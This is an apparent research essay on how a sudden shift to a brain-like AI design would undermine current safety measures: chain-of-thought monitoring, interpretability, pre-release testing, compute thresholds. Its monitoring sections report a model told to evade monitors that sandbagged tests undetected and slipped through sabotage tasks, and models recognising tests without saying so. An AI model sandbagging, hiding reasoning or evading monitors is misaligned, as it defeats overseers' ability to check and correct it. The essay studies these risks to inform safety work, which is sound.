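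Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm should consist of many separate innovations, perhaps 20, because evolution finds designs by small changes that each have to be useful. The genome has ample room for that many. Researchers might discover a few, build an early form of AGI and then need years to find the rest.

This argument shows that the parts were useful to animals, which is a lower standard than being useful to the AI industry. Byrnes points out that a system with most of the parts might still do nothing that a language model can't. Another comment compares the brain with a steam engine. Engineers developed the modern steam engine from cruder working machines, but someone copying a finished engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. Researchers copying the cortex could be in the same position. Those who reached a similar algorithm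 by improving existing software probably wouldn't be, because they would keep only the changes that helped.

### What Go suggests about the human range

Greenblatt tested the AlphaZero analogy with figures from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that also taught itself Go. In one training run its rating on the Elo scale, which measures strength from the results of games, rose from 2400 after 15 hours to 4000 after 40. He takes these ratings to correspond to about the thousandth-best human player and to someone slightly better than the best. If between 100,000 and a million people play seriously, the two are about 1.9 standard deviations apart in the distribution of human ability. The compute had grown by a factor of 40/15, or about 2.7, so the gain from each tenfold increase in compute was

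1.9 / log₁₀(40/15) ≈ 4.5 standard deviations.

Greenblatt lowers this to between 2 and 4. A single run can make progress look too fast, because its settings change during training and no single network size suits every stage. The final version of AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and apparently needed more compute to reach the same ratings.

He places a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5, which is 3 above the best human. The distance is 5.5. If each tenfold increase in compute brings s standard deviations, crossing that distance multiplies the compute by

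10^(5.5/s).

| Gain per tenfold compute (s) | Extra compute needed | Time if effective compute grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 68 times | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 560 times | 2.8 years |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | 4.6 years |

Greenblatt's own range is 30 to 300 times, which corresponds to s from about 3.7 to 2.2. The last row uses the figure he expects in practice when AI matches top professionals. He explains it in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which estimates the gain partly from exam results. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. He gives the estimate very wide error bars, and it is based on language models, so a new design might do better.

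How quickly a company could cross this range depends on how much compute the skilled version needs, so the calculation doesn't settle the disagreement. If Byrnes is right that 2 × 10^22 operations are enough, 300 times as much is 6 × 10^24, less than a third of what GPT-4 used. A company with a large data centre could then cross the whole range in one training run. Even 38,000 times Byrnes's figure would be only about 40 times GPT-4's compute. But if the skilled version already fills the largest data centre in the world, increasing compute 300-fold would take about two and a half years of growth.

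The longer history of game-playing programs supports Greenblatt's view. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and programs that relied on human games and rules of thumb came fairly close to the best players. Byrnes compares those older Go programs to language models, and AlphaGo and its successors to the next paradigm. As Greenblatt notes, the comparison implies that language models will automate a substantial share of human work before a new design overtakes them, and that the new design will use vast amounts of compute over a year or two. That would still be fast, but it would take far more compute than a small group with a few chips could supply.

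### Continuing where the old design stalls

Scott Alexander expects even less disruption. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that a new design will most likely take over when language models stall, and that progress will then continue at the same rate. Extrapolating from current models would then give about the right forecast, even if those models never reach AGI.

The first half of this argument is sound under ordinary conditions. While a new design is worse than the best existing model, it doesn't affect the best available performance, and when it catches up, it takes the lead without a jump. But the two designs need not improve at the same rate afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's scaling curve was steeper than the LSTM's, so its advantage grew with compute. A new design could likewise overtake the old one smoothly and then widen its lead.

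Even the smooth takeover depends on the rival being measurable on the same scale while it is behind. Most AI benchmarks can't meaningfully score a learner that can't yet use language, however quickly it is improving at something else. Its first score on those benchmarks could then be well above any other system's.

### DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity

DeepMind's safety plan assumes that AI's general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably as compute, data and research effort increase, but not that they will rise smoothly over time. If automated researchers did ten years' work in one year, capabilities could jump that year and still be continuous in DeepMind's sense, because the inputs would have jumped too. The plan allows for some surprises, provided they are rare, fairly small and limited to narrow skills. The assumption of smooth progress lets DeepMind prepare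 for the abilities it can foresee and test its safeguards as models improve.

One argument for the assumption is that large jumps are rare when many people work hard on the same goal, because they divide it into smaller problems. If all the problems must be solved, a breakthrough on one leaves progress limited by the others. If progress on one can substitute for progress on another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions and varies less than any one of them.

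DeepMind also relies on measurements of language models. Owen found in 2024 that extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute predicts scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using models that took a twentieth of the compute to train. Scores on single tasks are less regular, but DeepMind's researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct in one step. Their examples are GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a puzzle about hindsight, and in both the step took roughly ten times as much compute or more.

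Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. A model that gets each token right 90 per cent of the time, independently, answers 0.9^20, or 12 per cent, of the questions correctly. At 99 per cent per token, it answers 82 per cent correctly. Steady improvement on each token therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. DeepMind concedes in its plan that this is only partly reassuring, because users and attackers often need the whole answer to be right.

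All of these measurements concern models of broadly the same kind. They show that a given design improves smoothly with scale, but they are little evidence of what would happen in a switch to another design. DeepMind acknowledges in its plan that a large enough paradigm shift could create new problems and a different rate of progress, and says it would then have to fundamentally reconsider its approach. It also allows that a radically different training method within the plan's broad paradigm could follow its own scaling law and start well above the existing one, though it considers this unlikely. Byrnes's scenario, with enormous gains from little compute and little research, is the kind of jump that the assumption excludes.

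### Sudden jumps in other technologies

DeepMind draws on a study of technological history for the claim that jumps are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. It measured each jump by how many years early it came. For example, if a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and then rises from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years ahead. The study counts a jump of at least 10 years as substantial and one of at least 100 years as large. It calls a jump "robust" if it stands out clearly from the earlier trend.

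Twenty of the trends had a substantial jump and 15 had a large one, but many of these jumps came from sparse or irregular records. Only 12 trends, or 32 per cent, had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events produced these jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
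| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
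| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so 32 per cent is a loose upper bound for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of the 50 technologies on its list. Its guess is that a third of these would prove large and robust, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, and it says even this may be too high. Averaged over time, a trend in the AI Impacts study had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, robust jump in any year. AI Impacts also reviewed the arguments that AGI is more prone to jumps than other technologies and found them unconvincing, though not decisively so.

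Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a substantial jump. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in image recognition, though that trend was based on just two years of data. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a program four years ahead of the trend stands out.

But years of progress are a poor measure of sudden change in a field that moves as fast as AI. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a sudden thousandfold gain equals 6.3 years of progress. That gain would transform the industry, but it would fall short of the study's ten-year minimum for a jump. The absence of jumps in the two AI trends therefore doesn't rule out changes large enough to upset a forecast or a safety plan.

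The causes of the jumps are more informative than their frequency. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points to thresholds as a cause. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the record-holding ocean liner of 1909. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole distance, and by then they were about four times as fast as the ships. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if its engines first bring it to thousands of miles an hour. The first successful crossing by missile therefore had to be a huge jump in speed, and someone who followed rocket progress could have predicted it.

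Byrnes's scenario has the same structure. A learner that starts from nothing may improve for years at tasks that few people care about, then pass the threshold of useful language and reasoning with most of its advantages already in place. Nuclear weapons are another partial parallel, because they used a newly discovered physical effect and needed a minimum mass of material to work. But they also took one of the largest research projects in history, whereas Byrnes's scenario involves a small group of researchers.

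Other patterns weaken his argument. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps in trends that track a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 in other trends. Engineers can push one feature far by sacrificing the rest, as the German army did with the Paris Gun, which could shell Paris from 75 miles away but not accurately. General intelligence is closer to overall performance, which is harder to raise suddenly.

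Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, it is evidence against Alexander's expectation that a new design would keep improving at the old rate.

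### Observations that would separate the two scenarios

For the change to be as sudden as Byrnes expects, the algorithm must need little compute from the start, its parts must be of little use separately, and human text must not make its weaker versions useful. Each of these is possible, but the change would be that sudden only if all three were true, so the gradual scenario is more likely. Researchers could check some of these conditions before a new design overtook the transformer.

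| What to observe | Expected in the sudden scenario | Expected in the gradual scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Early versions combined with language models | No better than language models alone | Clearly better at some tasks |
| Where a new general ability first appears | In small, cheap training runs | On the largest clusters, more than a year earlier than on small ones |
| Effect of separate discoveries | Little until the last few are in place | A measurable gain from each |
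| Progress near human level | Very large gains from little extra compute or research | Steady gains that need much more of both |

Recurrent layers have been adopted gradually. The first models built on them were disappointing, and developers then got better results by combining them with attention. Because recurrent layers fit easily into a transformer, their history is weaker evidence about how quickly a learner based on the cortex could overtake existing designs.

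A more direct test would be a small system that learned from scratch, without human text, and became good at many unrelated tasks. As with rockets, researchers should track such systems by a suitable measure, such as the hours of experience they need to learn an unfamiliar skill, even while they score close to zero on ordinary benchmarks. If the hours needed fell quickly and the systems stayed cheap, a sudden change would become much more plausible.

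Past progress also offers some evidence. Forethought asks whether algorithms would have improved more slowly if companies had built fewer data centres. If so, good algorithms tend to emerge where the compute is, and a new design would probably appear first in large, expensive experiments. If small experiments would have found the same improvements anyway, a group with ten chips has a better chance of finding a new design first.

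A lack of public signs of a new design would be hard to interpret. Byrnes expects the design to look unimpressive until shortly before superintelligence, and a company with a promising but weak version might keep it secret. Useful partial versions would be much clearer evidence. Each one that improved existing AI and then took years to develop further would make a change within two years less likely.

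## Which safety measures depend on the present design

If a new design overtook the transformer within a year or two, its developers would have to rely mostly on existing safety measures, many of them developed for language models. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour measures that a company can add to its current training process at short notice. That is a sensible way to prepare for a transformer-based AGI, but some of those measures depend on properties that a new design might lack.

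### Reading written reasoning

A monitor, usually a second AI, can check a model's written reasoning for signs of a harmful plan. This works only if the model has to put the important steps into words and doesn't disguise them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates why present models have to write down their steps. If a harmful plan took 1,000 layers of computation, a frontier model with about 100 layers would have to write down its progress about ten times, and the monitor could read those notes.

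In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and other organisations described chain-of-thought monitoring as promising but fragile. They asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

Latent reasoning directly threatens the monitoring of written reasoning, because the steps stay in the model's internal numbers. A looped transformer, which is a mild form of latent reasoning, sends these numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Looping L layers T times gives an effective depth of L × T without adding weights. Ouro-2.6B, a small model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally loops four times, for an effective depth of 192.

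GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses loops as well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got through sabotage tasks unnoticed. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, in tests on reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions to alter that reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text.

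People disagree about how much the architecture is responsible for this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By this argument, looping is no worse than adding ordinary layers, which developers did for years without complaint. Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. TNW (2026) notes that people on both sides of the dispute co-wrote the 2025 paper.

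Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect of looping directly. They gave models questions along with a hint, such as the correct answer presented as the user's guess, and told the models to hide their reliance on it. Another AI then judged whether the written reasoning revealed it. If a model answers a share p₁ of questions correctly with the hint and p₀ without it, at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of its correct answers with the hint must be due to the hint. The score divides the share of those correct answers that the monitor flagged, f, by this minimum:

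score = f / ((p₁ − p₀)/p₁), up to a maximum of 1.

For example, if a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly with the hint and 40 per cent without it, at least half of its correct answers with the hint depend on it. If the monitor flags 30 per cent of those correct answers, its score is 30 divided by 50, or 60 per cent.

Increasing the number of loops from four to eight lowered the monitorability score of a 1.4-billion-weight model from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic questions and from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent on science questions. The effect was smaller on engineering questions and slight on the other five sets of tasks. Changes in accuracy did not explain the decline, but looped models as a group were no less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The models were small, and the researchers could vary the number of loops in only one family. The results fit Pachocki's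 claim that looping is not uniquely harmful, but they also suggest that greater depth can make monitoring harder, and developers are free to add more depth.

Monitoring can also get worse without a change of architecture. Pachocki and 14 colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better can also solve more without writing out their reasoning. Some architectural changes add to this ability. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about better text prediction. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that developers can recover some of the lost ability to monitor models by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, but this takes more compute.

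A design that reasoned entirely in internal numbers would leave no written reasoning for a monitor to read. Transformers can't yet reason this way on long problems, partly because they learned to reason from text that people wrote. BDH-CQ already does so on small puzzles. A monitor would have to judge such a system by its actions alone, which is less effective than also reading its reasoning.

### Looking inside the network

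Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its internal numbers, so their tools could partly replace reading its written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that it now focuses on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already bases some monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

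*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. It uses two copies of the model being studied. The first receives a list of numbers from inside that model and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and reconstructs the list from it. Training reduces the difference between the original list and the reconstruction, so a description that omits important information is penalised for the less accurate reconstruction it produces. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but did not say so.

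Researchers can retrain the tool for other language models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released versions for several open ones. It would be harder to adapt to a learner that had developed without language, because a copy of that learner couldn't write a description. A separate language model could try to write one, but it would have to learn an unfamiliar internal code. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than clarity, the descriptions might be useful for reconstruction but meaningless to people.

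Some evidence suggests that the problem of interpreting neural networks is more general, and easier, than researchers had thought. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied image and language models and concluded that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons had one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In *I Can See Everything*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers the work important but thinks the excitement about it was excessive. Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each neuron does is only a first step towards knowing what the whole system plans to do.

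If clear internal parts form in any network that learns about the world, interpretability could still work after a change of architecture, although researchers would need time to rebuild the tools. Cammarata's findings give this idea some support, because images and text are very different kinds of data. A harder test would be whether the same methods could find a hidden goal that testers had planted in a system with an unfamiliar learning rule.

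Continual learning would be a problem for tools that interpret a network's internals, even if the architecture stayed the same. A tool fitted to a network in January might give wrong results in March, after the network had changed how it represents information. Researchers would have to keep updating the tool and checking that it still worked.

### Testing before release

Developers test a finished model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, then decide whether and how to release it. They can apply the results to every copy, even six months later, because all copies have the same frozen weights. Tests can support what Shah and colleagues call an inability safety case, an argument that the system couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried.

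A system with continual learning could pass such a test one week and acquire the missing ability the next. Its copies would also learn different things. Suppose a company releases a million copies, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of learning a dangerous behaviour within a year. On average, ten of them would do so, and if the copies learned independently, the chance that at least one did would be above 99.99 per cent. Testing the original system would reveal almost nothing about this risk.

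Even when a model's weights are frozen, tests of it aren't fully reliable, because its behaviour varies with its instructions, its tools and the notes it keeps between sessions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Some models also detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor.

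A company could let one copy of the system learn, freeze it at intervals, test it and then send the update to customers. This would preserve much of the value of testing but lose some of the benefit of continual learning, because a system working for a particular firm couldn't adapt to it from day to day. Continual learning could also help developers correct faults. Shah and colleagues include training after release among the ways to deal with situations that the original training didn't cover. Whether the developer controls what the system learns matters greatly for safety.

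### Good behaviour learned from human text

Pretraining teaches a language model how people describe harm, keep promises and respond to requests. Developers then use examples and feedback to make it follow the better patterns consistently. OpenAI attributes some of Astra's improved alignment to the composition of its pretraining data. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol.

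Human text also contains plenty of bad behaviour for models to imitate, and DeepMind's plan includes research on suppressing harmful tendencies that come from pretraining. But the text still gives developers a useful starting point, because it contains many examples of the behaviour they want.

A system that learned from scratch would have no such starting point. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects alignment to be far harder under the new paradigm, and the risk of scheming and deception to be much greater. Once it had learned a language, such a system could find out what people value by reading about ethics, but this would give it no reason to share those values, and it might use the knowledge to manipulate people. Its developers would have to instil good motives through its rewards or built-in drives.

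Some of the present advantage would remain if Greenblatt is right that developers would mix human text into the training of almost any new design. But if a system gained more of its ability from its own experience, its behavior would be harder to predict from its pretraining.

### Oversight by AI assistants

Supervisors can't reward good work if they can't recognize it. DeepMind's main answer is amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the output of other AI systems. For example, two copies of a model might look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a human judge. The judge's verdict becomes training feedback. Because this process takes a lot of resources, developers would use a monitor that needs fewer to check most work and send only suspicious cases to the full process.

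Training a system on its overseers' feedback makes fewer demands on its design than any other measure that shapes its behaviour. The system must be able to learn from a feedback signal, which a transformer and a learner based on the cortex could both do. The overseers' feedback must also control enough of what the system learns. If a system running a shop learned mainly from its profits, it could learn that misleading customers increases profits, even if its overseers disapproved.

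The overseers also have to be able to follow the system's work. Shah and colleagues think they could supervise a system moderately more capable than themselves, but perhaps not a superintelligence. If a new design improved suddenly, the only trusted assistants might be older language models, which could be too weak to help. Copies of the new system would understand its work better, but they might help each other hide faults. A sudden increase in ability could therefore threaten this measure more than an unfamiliar architecture would.

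DeepMind's second line of defence treats an AI as an untrusted employee. Developers restrict what it can access, isolate it from other systems, and record its actions. These measures work regardless of the system's internal design, but they require control of its weights and hardware, which would be harder to maintain if Byrnes is right that one gaming chip is enough to run it. Such a chip has at most about 32 gigabytes of memory, so a thief could carry the whole system on a memory stick and run it almost anywhere.

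The table compares the effects of three possible changes. The entries are inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | What it needs | If reasoning becomes latent | If the system keeps learning | If it learns without human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | Important steps in words | Fails | Works if the system still reasons in words | Probably fails |
| Interpretability | Tools fitted to the network | Works, and matters more | Tools go out of date | Researchers must rebuild many tools |
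| Testing before release | Abilities that stay fixed | Works, but testers see less of the reasoning | Results go out of date | Works if testers have suitable tasks |
| Good behaviour from human text | Pretraining on that text | Mostly works | May weaken over time | Fails |
| Oversight by AI assistants | Learning from feedback that capable assistants help to give | Works with less evidence | Works if overseers control the feedback | Works if the assistants can follow the new system |
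| Access limits and isolation | Control of weights and hardware | Works | Needs regular review | Works, but is harder if the system is small |

### Goals that change during reasoning

DeepMind's plan leaves one relevant risk, goal drift, to future research. For example, a system trained to keep patients healthy might work on a hard medical problem and replace its simple idea of health with several more precise biological concepts. Nothing in its training would determine which of them it should pursue, so it may settle on a goal that its developers would reject. Researchers call this an ontological crisis. It could happen within a single long session, without any change to the weights, and the training that had made the system safe might no longer work.

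Goal drift differs from goal misgeneralisation, which the plan does cover. In goal misgeneralisation, a system behaves badly in an unfamiliar situation because it responds differently there, or because developers were wrong about its goal from the start. More varied training can help with misgeneralisation, but it is hard to train a system on concepts it hasn't formed yet.

Shah and colleagues set aside goal drift because reasoning during use seemed far too weak to cause it. They cited Cotra's 2020 expectation that AI would lag behind people for a long time at meta-learning (learning how to learn), and the difficulty of ARC puzzles for AI. They also inferred from the limits on sequential computation in a transformer that sufficiently powerful reasoning might not arise "without significant architectural innovation". An unforeseen design could provide that innovation, and goal drift would then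 become important just when many of their other measures were failing.

Goal drift may also become important sooner than Shah and colleagues expected. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that a transformer-based system can now work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, and written reasoning greatly relaxes the limit on sequential computation. These results weaken the case for waiting, but they don't show that Astra's goals drift, because the concepts a system learns to solve a puzzle may not affect its goals. Shah and colleagues recommend tracking progress in meta-learning. Developers could also check whether a model's stated and observed goals stay the same after it learns new concepts.

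The plan also defers the risk of AI editing its own weights, which it treats as unlikely in the foreseeable future. Zvi reports in *AI #193* that Astra can directly and usefully edit the weights of language models. Editing a model as a research task is still some way from a system changing itself while it works, but the two require some of the same skills.

### Compute thresholds and large data centres

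Governments have also tied some rules to the present design. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Training compute is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and it is a rough guide to ability, at least among models of similar design.

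This guide would fail for a brain-like system that needs as little compute as Byrnes expects. He estimates 2 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The EU threshold is 500 times that estimate, and the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models, 10^26 operations, is 5,000 times that estimate. Even the Commission's guideline for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all, 10^23 operations, is five times as high. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the EU threshold because of its abilities or reach, but only if it knows the model exists.

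Monitoring large data centres would have the same weakness. Governments could feasibly register the biggest sites and check what runs there, because such sites need enormous amounts of power and equipment. By contrast, ten Nvidia H100 chips draw about 7 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could train the new system once the method was known, and he considers knowledge of the large data centres only marginally helpful.

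Greenblatt argues that early versions would need large clusters, which suggests a more favourable view. The next table compares several versions with the EU threshold. Its last column assumes that the compute needed for the same result halves every six to eight months, as estimates for language models suggest. The second and fourth rows use a commenter's estimate of 3 × 10^23 operations for a human lifetime.

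| Version of the new design | Training compute | Compared with the EU threshold | Time until the same result needs less than the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's finished system | 2 × 10^22 | 500 times lower | None |
| One human lifetime of computation | 3 × 10^23 | 33 times lower | None |
| First version, 1,000 times less efficient than Byrnes's | 2 × 10^25 | 2 times higher | 6 to 8 months |
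| First version, 1,000 times a human lifetime | 3 × 10^26 | 30 times higher | 2.5 to 3.3 years |

If Greenblatt is right, the threshold would help the regulator identify the first developers, but the regulator would gradually miss more of those who followed. The threshold could still be valuable, because the early period might be when governments most need to learn that a new design exists.

Lowering the threshold to 2 × 10^22 operations would not solve the problem. A training run of that size takes about 14,000 H100 hours at 40 per cent of full speed, which would cost roughly $42,000 at $3 an hour. A rule that strict would cover many harmless research models, and officials would have trouble finding the few that mattered.

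Data centres would remain important after training, however much compute training took. If each copy of a system needs its own chip, running a million copies takes a million chips, and most such chips are in large facilities. Monitoring data centres could therefore help limit how widely someone used a dangerous system, even if it couldn't stop a small group from making one.

### Triggers based on ability

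Companies already use triggers that depend on what a model can do. A developer chooses a dangerous ability, devises tests for it, and decides which protections to add if a model reaches a given score. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity and introduced stricter isolation and broader monitoring for it. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement. Anthropic has warned prospective investors that it may soon meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

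This kind of trigger suits an unknown design better than a compute threshold, because a system that can break into protected networks is just as dangerous if it took little compute to train. But the trigger works only if someone runs the tests. A small group that didn't regard its system as advanced would have no reason to test it for dangerous abilities, and a regulator might not know that the group existed. The developer also learns the result only after at least part of the training, when the ability is already present. DeepMind's approach relies on forecasts to prepare protections before a model reaches the threshold, and those forecasts assume fairly smooth progress. If one training run took a new design from useless to superhuman, the trigger would come too late.

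Ability tests must also suit the system, and written questions wouldn't work for one that has no language. More capable systems might also deliberately do badly on them. A rule requiring tests throughout training and in more than one format could reduce these problems, but it would cost small developers more.

Pachocki has proposed a trigger that lies between compute and ability. It uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, log perplexity on OpenAI's main test data was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and the company expects further important abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until they can monitor AI better, for example with a successor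 to chain-of-thought monitoring.

Such a limit would catch a large improvement in pretraining efficiency, which a compute threshold could miss. But companies use different data, and OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so outsiders can't readily compare models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) says that OpenAI itself lists several weaknesses, including that written reasoning raises a model's abilities without improving its perplexity. For example, Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores, so nearly all the progress between them came from later training and reasoning.

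Perplexity would be even less useful if the paradigm changed. A system that learned from its own actions might never be very good at predicting human text, in which case a limit on text prediction wouldn't restrain it. The proposal is a reasonable way to slow progress on the present design, but it could give companies another reason to look for designs it doesn't cover.

A rule could instead concern the property that a safety measure needs. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers let outsiders examine models' written reasoning and publish four indicators. Two measure how natural the reasoning is and how faithfully it reflects the computation. The other two measure how well monitors detect bad behaviour and how much the written reasoning helps them. None of the three leading developers in its audit publishes all four. A move to latent reasoning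 would show up in these figures or leave a developer unable to provide them, regardless of the amount of compute. OpenAI has said it won't accept a loss of monitorability beyond some limit, but Gizmodo notes that the company didn't define the limit.

### Restrictions on research into algorithms

If a small group could train the dangerous system cheaply, the remaining way to delay it would be to slow the discovery of the algorithm. Governments could try to stop some of the toy-model experiments that Byrnes expects to produce the breakthrough, or require researchers to keep the results secret. He would like AGI to come later, but he thinks such regulation is so unlikely that it is hardly worth discussing.

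It would be hard even to define what the law should prohibit. A small experiment on a new kind of memory might lead towards brain-like AGI, or it might only make a chatbot cheaper to run, as Gated DeltaNet does, and the researcher may not know which. Many of the same experiments also serve safety. Byrnes says that nearly all the people he thinks are doing the most dangerous work describe it in terms that appeal to safety advocates, such as "robustness" or "interpretability". He believes they are sincere and expects regulators to believe them too.

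Enforcing a ban would require officials to inspect ordinary computers and private code, which would severely restrict scientific freedom. These restrictions would be easier to justify if experts agreed that a particular line of research was close to success, but on Byrnes's account there might be little sign of that until very late. A ban in one country would also leave researchers elsewhere free to continue, and cheap AI agents make it easier for newcomers to join them.

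Voluntary secrecy has a mixed record. In early 1939 Leo Szilard tried to persuade other physicists not to publish work on nuclear chain reactions, but a group in Paris published anyway. Physicists in the United States and Britain largely stopped publishing such results over the following year or so, when the war had made the danger clear and relatively few laboratories could do the work. AI research has far more participants, and they disagree about whether there is a danger.

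Public campaigns against AI could help the research that worries Byrnes most. Because most of these campaigns attack language models, someone trying to replace language models can present that work as an answer to the campaigners' concerns. A ban on very large training runs might also help this research if it pushed talented people towards designs that need less compute. Byrnes still supports efforts to explain the risk of other designs, though he expects these efforts to delay AGI only slightly.

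## How to divide safety work between the present design and an unknown one

Several of today's safety measures would fail under a new design, and the law could do little to delay one that needed few chips. Safety researchers therefore have to decide how much of their time to spend preparing for a new design. They now spend very little. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that more than 95 per cent of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to improve smoothly all the way to superintelligence. He adds that many of them agree when asked that the algorithms could change, but answer every other question about the future as if they won't.

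### DeepMind's "anytime" approach

Shah and colleagues prefer measures that a company can adopt at short notice, which they call an "anytime" approach. This favours empirical methods, which may be imperfect but which a company can start using soon. A theoretical method might give stronger guarantees, but it is useless if AGI arrives before anyone has finished it. They also think planning is infeasible without a basic picture of how developers will build AI, and the present design is the only detailed picture available.

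Shah and colleagues put off work on risks that depend on abilities they don't expect AI to gain soon. Researchers can design a safeguard much more easily once they know how a dangerous ability will arise, and by then the evidence may show that the worry was unfounded. But they can safely put off this work only if they will have warning before the risk arrives. Shah and colleagues expect that warning because they assume approximate continuity, an assumption that is weakest for a new design.

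A paradigm shift would be worse for DeepMind's safety plan than a stall in progress. If progress stopped, much of the company's safety research would become irrelevant, but most of the danger would also go away. The danger would remain under a new paradigm, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate.

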